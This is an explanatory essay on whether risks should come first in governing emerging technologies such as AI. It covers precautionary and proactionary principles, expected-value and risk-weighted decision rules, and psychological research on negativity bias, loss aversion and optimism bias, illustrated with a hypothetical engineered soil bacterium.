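# Negativity bias and worst-case planning: should risks come first when managing emerging technologies?

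## What it means to put risks first

In risk-first planning, planners look for a new technology's serious harms first and turn to its benefits only once they believe they can prevent those harms or live with them. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel traces precautionary rules in international environmental agreements back to the 1980s, on subjects from ozone-depleting chemicals to climate change. Much of the debate over governing artificial intelligence (AI) is about whether to treat it the same way. Some critics think people put risks first because of negativity bias, the tendency of a bad thing to affect people more than an equally large good thing. Others accept the need to prevent harm but also want best-case work, which means trying to identify very good outcomes and make them more likely.

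Suppose a laboratory has engineered a soil bacterium that supplies cereal crops with nitrogen, and a government must decide whether farmers may use it. The bacterium could raise harvests in poor countries and spare farmers the cost of fertiliser. It could also spread into wild land and change what grows there, and nobody could recall it.

A risk-first planner would begin by asking how the bacterium could escape, how fast anyone would notice, and what could stop it. Until the answers were good, the planner would keep the bacterium in sealed greenhouses and hardly consider the size of the harvest. A balanced planner would study the escape too, but would also estimate from the start how many people would go hungry for each year of delay, and what it would take for the poorest farmers to gain. The two might well make the same decision, such as a trial on a remote island, but they would have spent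 their money on researching different questions.

### Three questions in one argument

Disputes between planners like these usually mix up three questions. The psychological question is whether people focus too much on bad outcomes. The question of choice is whether the decision should be based on the worst thing that could happen. The question of allocation is how a government or a research field should divide money and talented people between preventing harm and pursuing benefits.

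Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. If psychologists showed that the government's advisers dwell on the escape far more than on the harvest, the government would have good reason to recheck the advisers' estimates, but the recheck could leave them unchanged or even raise them. The government would still have to decide what to do about a small but real chance of permanent damage. Advisers who gave both outcomes equal attention would face the same decision, and some would refuse the release on ethical grounds. As for allocation, a government could be right to ban the bacterium and still spend most of its research budget on better crops, if the ban costs little to enforce and plant breeding costs a lot.

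Concluding that a fear is false because it comes from a bias is a mistake that philosophers call the genetic fallacy. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) illustrates it with the argument that smoking bans must be wrong because Nazi Germany had one. The evidence that smoking harms people does not depend on whether the Nazis banned it.

Still, the causes of a belief affect how far we should trust it. The essay *The Genetic Fallacy* gives the example of a chess computer. People who can't evaluate its move trust it because they understand the program that produced it. By the same reasoning, evidence of bias is a reason to discount alarm that has no other support, and to look for evidence that doesn't depend on it. Such evidence is plentiful for tobacco but may be scarce for a new technology, so the question of bias is harder to set aside when the technology is new.

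### Expected value, and what to do without probabilities

The standard way to approach the question of choice is through expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the results. Put the good harvest at +100, the permanent damage at −1,000 and the present state of affairs at 0. If the chance of damage is 5%, the expected value of release is

(0.95 × 100) + (0.05 × −1,000) = 95 − 50 = +45.

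That is better than 0, so a government that maximises expected value will allow the release, even though the damage would be ten times as large as the benefit. It would refuse only if the chance of damage were above 1 in 11, or about 9%. A planner who looks only at the worst outcome (a rule decision theorists call maximin) compares −1,000 with 0 and refuses, even if the chance of damage is one in a million.

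A planner can also fall anywhere between those two. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, describes someone choosing between music school and law school. Music school offers a 10% chance of a career worth 10, and law school a 99% chance of a career worth 1; failure at either is worth 0. Music school has the slightly higher expected value, 1 against 0.99. Buchak argues that a reasonable person could accept all these numbers and still choose law school, because people differ in how much weight they give to worse outcomes. A cautious person might, for instance, square the probability of the better outcome, which gives law school a score of 0.98 and music school 0.1.

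With the same squaring, releasing the bacterium no longer looks worthwhile. The calculation starts from the worst outcome, −1,000, and adds the improvement of 1,100 that a good harvest would bring, weighted by 0.95 squared instead of 0.95. The total is about −7. So two officials can agree on all the facts and values and still vote differently without either being biased.

Buchak does think people can be too cautious, as when someone with a 98% chance of succeeding in music chooses law instead. Differences in caution matter most in a single large gamble, because over a long series of similar gambles the results average out and most people choose alike. Releasing an organism that nobody can recall is a clear case of a single gamble.

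Cautious rules of this sort already appear in guidance for AI systems. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on aligning AI models with a written specification, includes a rule that the model should accept a worse expected outcome in exchange for less variance (a narrower spread of results) when the consequences might be irreversible. The rule states this tradeoff explicitly and involves no claim about anyone's psychology.

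All of these calculations need a probability. Economists speak of risk when probabilities are available, as with dice or car accidents, and of Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, when people can name the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. If ecologists can say only that the chance of damage is between 5% and 20%, the expected value of release is between +45 and −120, and the government doesn't know whether it is positive. If they can't give even a range, the government can't calculate an expected value. Most new technologies probably fall between risk and Knightian uncertainty, with some evidence from related cases but no probability that all the experts would accept.

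The arithmetic also shows why allocation has to be decided separately. Suppose the government can fund one project before the release. Containment research would cut the chance of damage from 5% to 4%, which raises the expected value from 45 to 56. Crop research would increase the benefit from 100 to 120, which raises the expected value to 64. Crop research is the better buy here, even though the possible harm is much larger than the benefit. If containment research could cut the chance of damage to 3%, the expected value would be 67, and containment would be the better buy.

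How much a project changes matters as much as how bad the worst case is. An official who squares probabilities would choose containment even at 4%, by roughly 14 to 11, so how officials weigh probabilities does affect the allocation, but they still need to estimate what each project would achieve. Advocates of spending on existential hope, the chance of an event that greatly raises the expected value of the future, likewise have to show that the money would make a difference.

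### Weak and strong precaution

In law and policy, the risk-first position usually takes the form of the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require action against serious harm before anyone has proved the harm. Buchak divides these rules mainly into weak and strong versions. Under the weak version, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to hold back from precautions. The strong version treats that uncertainty as a reason to take precautions, and requires serious measures if nobody can rule out serious harm.

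Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration is the usual example of the weak wording. It bars states from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. So the government in the example couldn't put off cheap monitoring of the fields just because nobody had proved that the bacterium spreads. The Wingspread Statement of 1998 is stronger. It states that precautionary measures "should be taken" when an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect.

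Critics attack both the weak and the strong wording, and Steel treats the two attacks as a dilemma. The critics argue that the weak wording is true but trivial, since no sensible person demands complete certainty before taking care. They argue that the strong wording undermines itself, because precautions can also do harm. For example, a ban on the bacterium might leave people hungry and keep fertiliser running into rivers. Because these harms are also plausible and serious, the strong wording would require the government to act against its own ban.

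Some defenders reply that the principle should apply only above a minimum standard of evidence, but Steel points out that this doesn't help when the harms of the precaution also meet that standard. Steel hopes instead that proportionality, which means fitting the response to the size of the risk, can work if it is stated more exactly than earlier defenders have stated it. The strong wording seems unusable unless planners count the downsides of caution, which is much of what the balanced planner already does. The charge of triviality is less secure, because it depends on whether officials and companies actually use a lack of proof as a reason to wait, and only the historical record can show that.

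### Two opposed starting points

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas gave the risk-first position a philosophical foundation in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) quotes the book's central rule, which is to "give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss". Jonas defended the rule on the grounds that modern technology had raised the stakes enormously and people's ability to predict its effects had not kept up. The rule rests on an axiom that nobody may ever gamble with the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole. This axiom is narrower than the rule, since it would forbid the bacterium only if its spread threatened humanity itself. Applying the rule to smaller harms requires a further argument.

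Jonas's view of psychology was close to the critics' own. Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a “strong” normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, quotes Jonas calling the perception of evil "infinitely easier" than the perception of good. Critics see this as a distortion, but Jonas found it useful because people learn what they value by noticing what they dread to lose. He accepted that what people fear most may not be what most deserves fear, and he described fear as a useful first word in the search for the good, but not the last. He also thought people fear too little where it matters most, because the fate of distant generations doesn't move them, and so they have a duty to work up that fear by imagination. If he was right, the same person can be too alarmed by a vivid danger and not alarmed enough by a slow one.

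Hans Jonas's rule goes further than the precautionary principle that governments have adopted. *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution* (Guillaume, 2019) explains that the legal principle is provisional, so officials adjust their measures as the science improves. Jonas thought that the uncertainty would never go away and that the possibility of the worst outcome was enough to justify precaution, whatever its probability. His rule is therefore usable under Knightian uncertainty, where the probabilities needed to calculate expected value are unknown. But someone who follows it has no clear reason to relax if later evidence shows that the worst outcome is unlikely.

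Max More set out a rival rule in *The Proactionary Principle*, after a 2004 summit of the Extropy Institute, a group that promoted technological progress. He argued that people's freedom to innovate is valuable, so the burden of proof belongs to those who want to restrict a technology. In his view, they should count the opportunities that a restriction would destroy, and should restrict only where the possible harm is both severe and reasonably probable. In the first version, More also told assessors to "allow for common reasoning biases". By the 2005 version, he had turned that phrase into a set of procedures, including the use of disinterested experts and a devil's advocate.

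More classifies wordings of the precautionary principle by the seriousness of the harm they cover, so he calls a version strong if it covers even minor harms. His objections to the principle concern all three questions. He argues that its users assume the worst case and imagine that inaction is safe. He also argues that they let fear of synthetic chemicals distract them from natural ones, and that time and money spent on hypothetical threats can't be spent on proven ones.

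The point about budgets is sound, but a preference for proven threats works against caution about anything new, since a new technology has no record of harm. More's list of priorities also ranks irreversible effects above temporary ones, which favors caution about the bacterium. His warning that wide use of the principle would have deprived the world of chlorinated water and X-rays counts against the strong wording, but much less against Rio's, which is limited to cost-effective measures.

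### The charge of bias in the AI debate

In June 2023 the debate over starting points turned to psychology. Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*, reported on an essay of nearly 7,000 words in which Andreessen, a venture capitalist, argued that AI would save the world and that people should stop "freaking out" about it. AEI's *How ‘Negativity Bias’ Skews the Conversation About Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a blog post from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, appeared a day later. It argued that Andreessen had left out negativity bias, which connects the various fears of AI. On this account, anxious ancestors survived more often than relaxed ones, and their descendants still scan for threats in a much safer world.

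The post defines negativity bias as a propensity to look for problems "whether they exist or not", then supports it with Adam Smith's remark that pain is nearly always a sharper sensation than the corresponding pleasure. Smith's remark is a different claim, because someone can feel losses more keenly than gains and still predict accurately which losses are coming. The post also doesn't measure bias in the people who worry about AI, and an evolutionary story about the savannah can't show how biased they are.

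*The Negativity Crisis of AI Ethics* makes a more specific version of the charge, arguing that this academic field is gloomy because the way it is organised puts pressure on its members to portray AI critically. If that is right, it is a better reason to distrust the field's overall picture, since it concerns how a particular body of work came about, though any single warning in that work could still be correct.

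AEI's author conceded that Andreessen could be accused of "the opposite error", looking only at the upside, and called AI a mix of blessings and problems. In a follow-up post that summer, AEI argued that people who want to pause AI research overlook the benefits a pause would forgo, and that caution often has downsides even when it seems to have none. That argument holds whether or not anyone is biased, because a delay forgoes the same benefits whatever its motive. The June post ends by recommending that society maximise the gain from AI while mitigating the pain. Someone could reach that view about allocation without any theory of negativity bias.

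## Laboratory studies of negativity bias

AEI backed its charge of bias with a remark by Adam Smith. Psychologists have far better evidence, and two long reviews collected much of it in 2001. One of them, Rozin and Royzman's *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion*, divides the bias into four forms. The evidence is better for some forms than for others.

Rozin and Royzman use the term negative potency for the plainest case of negativity bias, in which a bad event has more effect than a good event of the same size on some objective scale. For example, losing $100 hurts more than winning $100 pleases. They also cite a study of American presidential elections in which economic downturns reduced the vote for the president's party, while upturns barely increased it. Researchers can demonstrate negative potency only where they have a scale such as money, weight or temperature, and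 nobody has one for comparing a good harvest with a damaged ecosystem.

Bad events also seem to gain force faster than good ones as they get closer, which Rozin and Royzman call a steeper gradient. For example, dread of an operation might climb sharply in the last few days, while pleasure at a coming holiday builds more slowly. Rozin and Royzman admit that the evidence is thin, and the clearest comes from animal experiments in the 1940s.

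Negativity dominance means that people judge a combination of good and bad events to be worse than the sum of its parts. Suppose someone finds losing $100 exactly as bad as winning $150 is good. Those figures already allow for potency, so if both events happen, the person should feel neutral. Under negativity dominance, the person feels worse off. In Rozin and Royzman's favourite example, a cockroach can ruin a delicious meal by touching it briefly, but no food is good enough to make a plate of cockroaches appetizing. They consider dominance the most robust of the four forms of negativity bias. It may also matter most for technology, because new technologies nearly always have both good and bad effects.

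Negative differentiation means that people describe bad things in more detail and with a richer vocabulary than good ones, and distinguish more negative emotions than positive ones. An adviser could probably list a dozen ways for the soil bacterium to go wrong and only two or three for it to go right. The longer list might look like the stronger case even if each harm on it were small.

Rozin and Royzman acknowledge a large literature on positive biases and don't claim that people are gloomy in general. They describe a positivity offset, a tendency to treat nearly neutral things as slightly good. Some of the research they cite suggests that bad outweighs good only when both are strong.

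In the other review, *Bad Is Stronger Than Good* (2001), Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues make a broader claim. They cover topics from unpleasant smells to childhood abuse and conclude that bad is stronger than good across psychology, with hardly any exceptions. They didn't search the literature systematically. They began with about 100 replies to a request on a psychologists' email list, and they put breadth ahead of the rigour of the evidence in any one area. Such a request probably brings in more confirmations than failures, although they also looked for reversals.

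One study followed people's well-being from day to day. A bad day tended to lower well-being the next day, but a good day had no noticeable effect on it. In a diary study of everyday events, bad events worsened bad moods and reduced good ones, while good events affected only good moods. Another team filmed people's faces as they sat alone smelling various odours, then asked raters to judge from the film whether each odour was pleasant, unpleasant or neutral. The raters were most accurate for unpleasant odours and least accurate for pleasant ones.

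The review also compares lottery winners with people paralysed in accidents. About a year later, the winners were no happier than a control group, and the accident victims were less happy. Baumeister and colleagues concede that nobody can show the two events are equal in size. The broader idea that people get used to good things faster than to bad ones also has weak support. *Letting Go of the Negative, Holding on to the Positive?* (2025) describes the earlier evidence for it as limited and the studies as too small to settle the matter.

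Baumeister and colleagues write that good may still prevail "by superior force of numbers", since many good events can outweigh one bad one. They therefore don't predict that people will end up with a negative view of life, or of a technology. Someone who has had one upsetting conversation with a chatbot and a hundred useful ones could still like it on balance.

### How much more do losses weigh?

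Measuring potency requires a scale, and money provides one, so the most exact measurements are of loss aversion, the tendency to weight a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. Researchers measure it by offering a mixed gamble, which can end in either a gain or a loss. Suppose a player will lose $100 if a coin lands tails. The researcher raises the prize for heads until the player doesn't care whether to play or not. If that happens at $200, the loss weighs twice as much as an equal gain, and the player's loss aversion coefficient, λ, is 2. The gamble has to be mixed because λ multiplies every loss, so in a choice between two gambles that offer only losses, it multiplies both sides and cancels out.

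The general formula is

λ = [w⁺(p) × u(gain)] ÷ [w⁻(1 − p) × u(loss)],

where p is the probability of winning, w⁺ and w⁻ are the weights that the player gives to the probabilities of winning and losing, and u is the value that the player puts on a sum of money. With equal weights and a constant value for each dollar, this reduces to 200 ÷ 100 = 2. But many researchers assume that each extra dollar matters a little less than the one before. If value rises with the amount to the power of 0.88, a common assumption, the same choice gives a λ of 1.84. Some of the disagreement between studies is therefore about modelling, and would remain even if all the participants chose alike.

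For years the standard estimate of loss aversion was 2.25, from a 1992 paper by Tversky and Kahneman. It was the median for 25 graduate students at elite American universities, who chose between lotteries with no real money at stake. A much more reliable estimate comes from *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, in which Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) collected 607 estimates from 150 articles. The mean was 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.820 and 2.102. Few features of the studies' designs made much difference to the estimates.

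The working paper *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021) compares its own figures with the lower ones from earlier meta-analyses. Walasek and colleagues (2018) found a loss-aversion coefficient of 1.31. They used only published experiments on mixed gambles whose raw data they could get, which left 19 estimates, and refitted all the data with a single model. Neumann and Böckenholt looked only at consumers choosing between brands and found 1.49, or 1.73 after allowing for differences between studies. Unpublished studies tended to show less loss aversion than published ones.

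The three teams drew on different kinds of choices, and Brown and colleagues mostly accepted each paper's estimate regardless of the model used to produce it. Their average is also sensitive to a few extreme values, including one above 23. The median of the estimates they collected is 1.69. In 85 cases a paper gave both the mean and the median for the same participants, and in those cases the means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71. A typical person is probably less loss averse than the headline figure suggests. Still, about 94% of the estimates are above 1, so there is little doubt that people tend to weigh losses more than gains.

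The exact number by which losses are multiplied could matter for a decision. In the example of the soil bacterium, with a 5% chance of damage, release had an expected benefit of 95 and an expected loss of 50. An official who multiplied the loss by 1.955 would get 95 − 97.75 = −2.75 and refuse the release. With 1.69 the total would be +10.5, and with 1.31 it would be +29.5, so in either case the official would allow it.

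It isn't clear that the official should multiply the −1,000 by λ. If that figure already includes everything that makes permanent damage bad, multiplying it counts the same concern twice. Loss aversion also has no bearing on the 5%.

### Corns's objections

In *Rethinking the Negativity Bias*, the philosopher Corns (2018) argues that psychologists should give up the general principle that bad is stronger than good, because no result could confirm or refute it in its present form. Corns concentrates on the review by Baumeister and colleagues, the one later researchers cite most, but means the criticism to apply to the whole literature.

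Part of the problem is that "stronger" is loosely defined. Baumeister and colleagues define a stronger effect as one that is larger, more consistent, more multifaceted or more lasting, but an effect can have one of these properties without the others, as when a fright is intense but lasts only a minute. Corns finds more than a dozen other measures in their review, including how well something predicts the length of a marriage and how well people remember it. Some of these measures conflict. Baumeister and colleagues count slower processing of bad information as strength because people are thinking about it more, but they also count faster processing as strength because the information is important. With such loose criteria, almost any difference between good and bad supports the principle that bad is stronger.

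Classifying events as "good" or "bad" causes similar problems. A colleague's detailed criticism of a draft is useful but unpleasant, so it isn't obvious which kind of event it is. People also differ in what they find pleasant, as with roller coasters. In one experiment, the researchers classed a sugary substance as the good stimulus even though participants said it tasted unpleasant. Corns adds that the literature confuses the claim that bad events cause more emotion than good ones with the claim that bad emotions have larger effects of their own.

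The objection about size is the most damaging. A fair test must compare good and bad events of equal magnitude. But if the only evidence of an event's magnitude is its effect on people, a larger effect from the bad event might just mean that the bad event was bigger. Rozin and Royzman admit that equating good and bad events is difficult, and Baumeister and colleagues concede the same about the lottery winners. Corns argues that researchers can't solve the problem until they settle what they mean by good, bad and strong.

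Corns also offers other explanations for many of the findings:

- **Information.** Learning that someone is a liar may change an impression more than learning that the person is kind, because lying is more revealing. On this account a revealing good trait, such as brilliance, should outweigh an unrevealing bad one, such as clumsiness.
- **Expectation.** An insult from a partner may matter more than a hug because people expect hugs from their partners and don't expect insults.
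- **Momentousness.** Baumeister and colleagues count trauma as evidence because it has no positive opposite. Corns replies that without an opposite there is nothing to compare, and that an epiphany might be an opposite anyway.
- **The task.** In one study, students who used more negative words gained more in health, but the researchers had asked them to write about traumatic experiences, for which negative words were appropriate.

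Corns accepts that narrower claims could still be true, for instance that people remember events they judge negative better than those they judge positive. Researchers would have to test each claim separately.

Loss aversion withstands these objections best, because researchers measure its strength only by what people choose, and a gain and a loss can be equal on a single scale. The finding that bad days carry over into the next day still holds as a description of people's lives, but nobody showed that the bad days and the good days were equally intense. Dominance doesn't need an outside scale, since it starts from people's own ratings of each part. The cockroach is a poor example of dominance, though, because cockroaches can carry germs. A meal that one has touched may really be worse, so reluctance to eat it isn't necessarily a bias.

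### The smoke detector principle

Baumeister and colleagues argue that the bias evolved because an animal that misses a chance of food can usually find more, while one that ignores a predator once may die. Nesse (2018) turns this reasoning into a formula in *The smoke detector principle*. People tolerate a smoke detector that goes off when they burn toast because false alarms do little harm and a missed fire could be disastrous.

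Suppose an animal hears a noise that might be a lion. Running away costs some energy, C, whether or not a lion is there. Staying costs nothing if there is no lion, but leads to a large loss, L, if there is one. If the probability of a lion is p, the expected cost of staying is p × L. Assuming that running gives complete protection, the animal does better to run whenever C is less than p × L, or

p > C ÷ L.

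The probability of danger above which an animal should act is the loss from a false alarm divided by the loss that acting would avert. In Nesse's example, running uses 100 calories and a lion attack is equivalent to losing 10,000, so the animal should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. When the chance is exactly 1%, 99 alarms in 100 are false.

If the animal hears 1,000 noises, each with a 2% chance of being a lion, running every time uses 100,000 calories. Staying every time leads to about 20 attacks and a loss of 200,000 calories. Running is much better, even though about 980 of the alarms are false. If running averted only half of the loss, the threshold for running would double to 2%, and the animal would break even. Nesse had already stated the comparison more generally in a short piece, *What's Your Law?* (2004), which weighs the burden of a defence against the expected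 harm without it.

This is ordinary expected value, and the formula gives the same 1-in-11 threshold for the soil bacterium as before, since refusing means losing 100 to avert a loss of 1,100. The threshold is much higher than the animal's because refusing means giving up much more relative to the danger. An instinct that evolved for precautions requiring little sacrifice could mislead people when a precaution means giving up a lot.

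The formula also doesn't require anyone to overestimate danger. An animal could know that the chance of a lion is 2% and still be right to run. A long record of false alarms is therefore weak evidence of bias unless critics also show the losses from those alarms and the losses a missed threat would have caused. Nesse adds that better information reduces false alarms without reducing safety, which is a reason to study how the bacterium spreads before deciding.

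### When good things are rare

Other psychologists explain negativity bias by how often people meet good and bad things. Most people get many more smiles than frowns, so a frown is more noticeable and more informative. If they are right, good things should affect people more than bad things where good things are rarer.

Sperlich (2024), in *A Dual-Force Perspective on Evaluative Conditioning*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Cologne, reports a test of this prediction. In evaluative conditioning, people come to like or dislike something neutral, such as a coloured shape, because they repeatedly see it next to something pleasant or unpleasant. Sperlich and Christian Unkelbach reanalysed data from an earlier meta-analysis and found no significant negativity bias, though this seems an obvious place to find one. Bad pairings had an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations and good pairings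 0.33, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Sperlich and Unkelbach suspected that no bias appeared because researchers normally show equal numbers of good and bad items.

In the first experiment, participants spun a wheel of fortune 120 times. One group won 96 times and failed to win 24 times, and the other had the reverse. After every spin, a shape appeared beside the result. Four shapes always appeared with the common result and one with the rare result. Participants then rated how much they liked each shape, from −2 to +2, with 0 as neutral. Later experiments changed the losing message to "You lost" or replaced the lottery with pictures of appealing and unappealing animals. The average ratings were as follows.

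| Experiment (people analysed) | Rare good | Common good | Rare bad | Common bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, win or no win (70) | 1.36 | 0.77 | −0.79 | −0.68 |
| Lottery, win or lose (135) | 0.95 | 0.70 | −0.91 | −0.61 |
| Lottery or animal pictures, online (192) | 0.97 | 0.65 | −0.58 | −0.16 |
| Dog pictures (189) | 0.74 | 0.36 | −0.17 | −0.01 |

In every experiment, people rated the shape paired with the rare result more extremely, whether that result was good or bad. The effects were small. They were not statistically significant in two further experiments with 200 people each, which used fewer pairings and showed each person both distributions. The result of the first lottery experiment also fell just short of significance if Sperlich included participants who had reported poor concentration, though the plan set in advance was to exclude them. In a conference summary, *(No) Valence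 Asymmetries in Evaluative Conditioning*, Sperlich and Unkelbach reported the same symmetrical pattern and a total of 785 participants across their studies.

The results in the table show that rarity adds weight to an outcome, but not that it adds enough to produce a negativity bias on its own. Among people who saw mostly good results, the bad shape ended up clearly further from neutral than the good ones only in the win-or-lose lottery. In the last two experiments, the good shapes were further away. Participants may have liked the shapes slightly from the start, and there was no unpaired shape to check this against. In-Mind's *Negativity Bias*, a popular article on the research, describes the match with the hypothesis as perfect, which is too strong, but it also accepts that evolution may predispose people to give bad things more weight.

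Some older experiments are hard to reconcile with the rarity explanation. In one, unpleasant personality traits attracted more attention than pleasant ones even though both appeared equally often. Sperlich answers that people bring to the laboratory what they have learned about how common such traits are in real life. That is plausible, but it makes the rarity explanation harder to refute, because a researcher can appeal to frequencies in the experiment or in real life, whichever fits the result. The evolutionary explanation doesn't account for why people give good results more weight when they are rare.

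*Valence Asymmetry in Cognition* (2026) combines the two explanations in one formal framework. It calls them valence-driven, when an event gets extra processing because it is bad, and distinctiveness-driven, when it gets extra processing because it stands out. An unpleasant and unusual event could attract attention for both reasons. The framework requires researchers to state how they tell good stimuli from bad ones, which was one of Corns's demands. The paper also points out that some explanations depend on a hidden assumption about how likely people are to encounter something. The advantage of watching for lions, for example, depends on how often one is likely to meet a lion.

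### Some people lean further than others

People differ widely around these averages. Neta (2026), in *Facing Ambiguity*, reviews experiments with images that can be read as either good or bad. A surprised face, for example, could belong to someone who has just seen a car crash or found a $100 bill. Some people regularly choose the bad reading and others the good one. They lean the same way with ambiguous scenes and words, and their leanings stay fairly stable over periods of up to a year. But children lean more negative than adults, and adults become more positive with age.

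Neta thinks nearly everyone starts with the negative reading and some people then revise it. Researchers who tracked participants' mouse movements found that people who ended up choosing "positive" often moved towards "negative" first. Telling people to wait before answering produced more positive answers. People who lean towards negative readings tend to have more depression and anxiety, but this leaning isn't always a mistake. Neta suggests that the first reaction helps people prepare for threats, and that overriding it may be most useful in safe surroundings.

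Fazio, Pietri and colleagues (2015), in *Positive versus Negative Valence*, also treat how people weigh good against bad as a basic personality difference. They distinguish it from a learning bias that arises in games where players discover what an object does only by choosing it. Players who wrongly think an object is good will choose it and discover their mistake, but those who wrongly think it is bad will avoid it and may never find out. This can leave people with too many negative beliefs even if they weigh every result they see correctly.

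If people differ this much, a laboratory average is weak evidence about a particular adviser or AI researcher. A field could attract people who lean negative or people who lean positive, and critics who claim either would have to measure the people in it.

### From coin tosses to new technologies

In the wheel-of-fortune experiment, each point was worth one cent, and every participant received a bonus of one euro. Such small stakes let researchers make the good and bad outcomes equal, vary one thing at a time and repeat the test, none of which anyone can do with the release of a new technology. If people give extra weight to losses even when only a few dollars are at stake, it is reasonable to suspect that officials sometimes do so too.

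The size of the effect is much harder to apply to new technologies. A coefficient of about 2 describes gambles in which the player knows the odds and bears the loss personally. The damage from a new technology may fall on other people, decades later, with odds that nobody knows. Neta's participants could shift their answers by waiting a moment, and officials have months to reconsider, but they may spend those months discussing the danger with people who share their first reaction.

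When a harm is remote, it is uncertain even whether people worry too much or too little. If bad events lose force with distance faster than good ones do, and people treat faint or neutral signals as slightly good, then they may worry too little about a slow danger that is still far off. That would fit Jonas's complaint that the fate of distant generations doesn't move people. Optimism bias, the tendency to expect better outcomes than the evidence supports, could have the same effect. The evidence that bad events lose force faster is too thin to settle the question, but negativity bias alone doesn't show that people overrate the long-term dangers of AI.

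The learning bias that Fazio and colleagues describe is a more specific reason to worry about excessive caution. A government that wrongly fears the bacterium and keeps it sealed in greenhouses may never discover how much food it would have produced. But a player who tries a bad object in the game loses a few points and knows better next time, while a government that releases a harmful organism would discover its mistake too late to recall the organism.

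## Experiments on planning and over-optimism

Planners are usually optimistic about their own projects, even though bad outcomes weigh heavily on people. Students hand in work later than they predicted, and governments spend more on railways than they budgeted. Psychologists attribute much of this to optimism bias. The evidence for this bias is good where researchers have compared predictions with results, but weaker where they have only asked people whether they are luckier than everyone else.

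### Do people think they are safer than average?

In the late 1970s the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 students to compare their own chances of various events with the average person's. *Egocentrism and Focalism in Unrealistic Optimism (and Pessimism)*, by Kruger and Burrus, reports that the students on average thought good events, such as living past 80, were more likely to happen to them than to others, and bad events, such as lung cancer, less likely. Participants in studies like this usually answer on a scale from −3 (much less likely than average) to +3 (much more likely). Some people do face a lower risk than average, but others face a higher one, so accurate answers should average about zero. A group average below zero for a disease therefore suggests that people in the group tend to underestimate their relative risk.

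Other researchers have found the same pattern many times. FORRT's *Why it won't happen to me*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records that a 2020 repeat of one of Weinstein's later studies replicated the result, with a weaker effect of 0.40 standard deviations. After a tornado struck Iowa City in 2006, researchers polled students, other residents and people whose neighbourhoods the storm had damaged. According to Nautilus' *Why Everyone Thinks They're Safer Than Average*, all three groups thought themselves less likely than the average person to be hit in future, and still thought so a year later.

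But repeating a study doesn't help if the measure itself is faulty. Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, argued that people with no bias at all could give the same answers. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, illustrate this with lung cancer, which about 6% of people in Britain get. Imagine that everyone knows their own future. The 6% who will get the disease circle +3. The other 94% know that they are safer than average, and cautiously circle −1. The group average is

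(0.06 × 3) + (0.94 × −1) = −0.76.

A researcher would read that as optimism, though nobody has made a mistake. The answers would average zero only if the unlucky 6% circled a number almost 16 times as far from zero as everyone else's, and the scale stops at 3. Small samples make the problem worse, because they tend to include too few of the unlucky. Real people don't know their futures, but the distortion remains as long as they know something relevant, such as whether they smoke.

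Rare good events can distinguish the two explanations. Optimists should expect more than their share of them. If the statistical explanation is right, most people will correctly say that they are less likely than average to marry a millionaire, so the group will look pessimistic. Harris and colleagues asked 102 female students at Cardiff University to rate their chances of experiencing 40 events compared with average, from −5 (less likely) to +5 (more likely). Bad events averaged −0.32, the usual apparent optimism. Good events, many of which the researchers had chosen for their rarity, averaged −0.46, which looks like pessimism. The students' estimates of how common the events were explained 58% of the variation between events, and how much they wanted each event explained nothing more. Across five studies, the team found no sign of real optimism. In two of them, people overestimated the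 chance of severe outcomes compared with neutral ones.

Kruger and Burrus had found a similar pattern with 50 students in Illinois. They argued that people think about their own chances and forget that the same facts apply to everyone else. However, the students also estimated their own chances and the average person's chances separately, and the differences between these estimates showed optimism about both good and bad events, whether common or rare. The statistical account does not easily explain that result, so some of the optimism is probably real, though smaller than Weinstein's method suggests.

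American football avoids the statistical problem because every win for one team is a loss for another. With 32 teams playing 16 games each, teams must average 8 wins. In *Optimism Bias in Fans and Sports Reporters*, Love, Kopeć and Guest (2015) asked 1,116 fans to predict wins for the coming season. The fans predicted an average of 9.59 wins for their favourite team and 6.10 for the team they most disliked. Reporters assigned by the broadcaster ESPN to cover particular teams predicted an average of 8.93 wins for those teams. Both groups must have been too optimistic overall, although supporting a team isn't the same as planning a project.

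### Predicting one's own work

The planning fallacy is the belief that one's own project will go to plan even though most similar projects have run late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their honours theses. The students predicted an average of 33.9 days, but those who finished within the next two semesters took an average of 55.5. Fewer than a third finished by the time they had predicted. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could. These predictions averaged 48.6 days, and fewer than half of the students met them.

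The predictions were informative, since students who expected to take longer generally did. In a later experiment, Buehler and colleagues removed the bias by telling people to connect their predictions with their past experience of similar tasks. People who predicted someone else's finishing time made more use of the past and erred towards pessimism.

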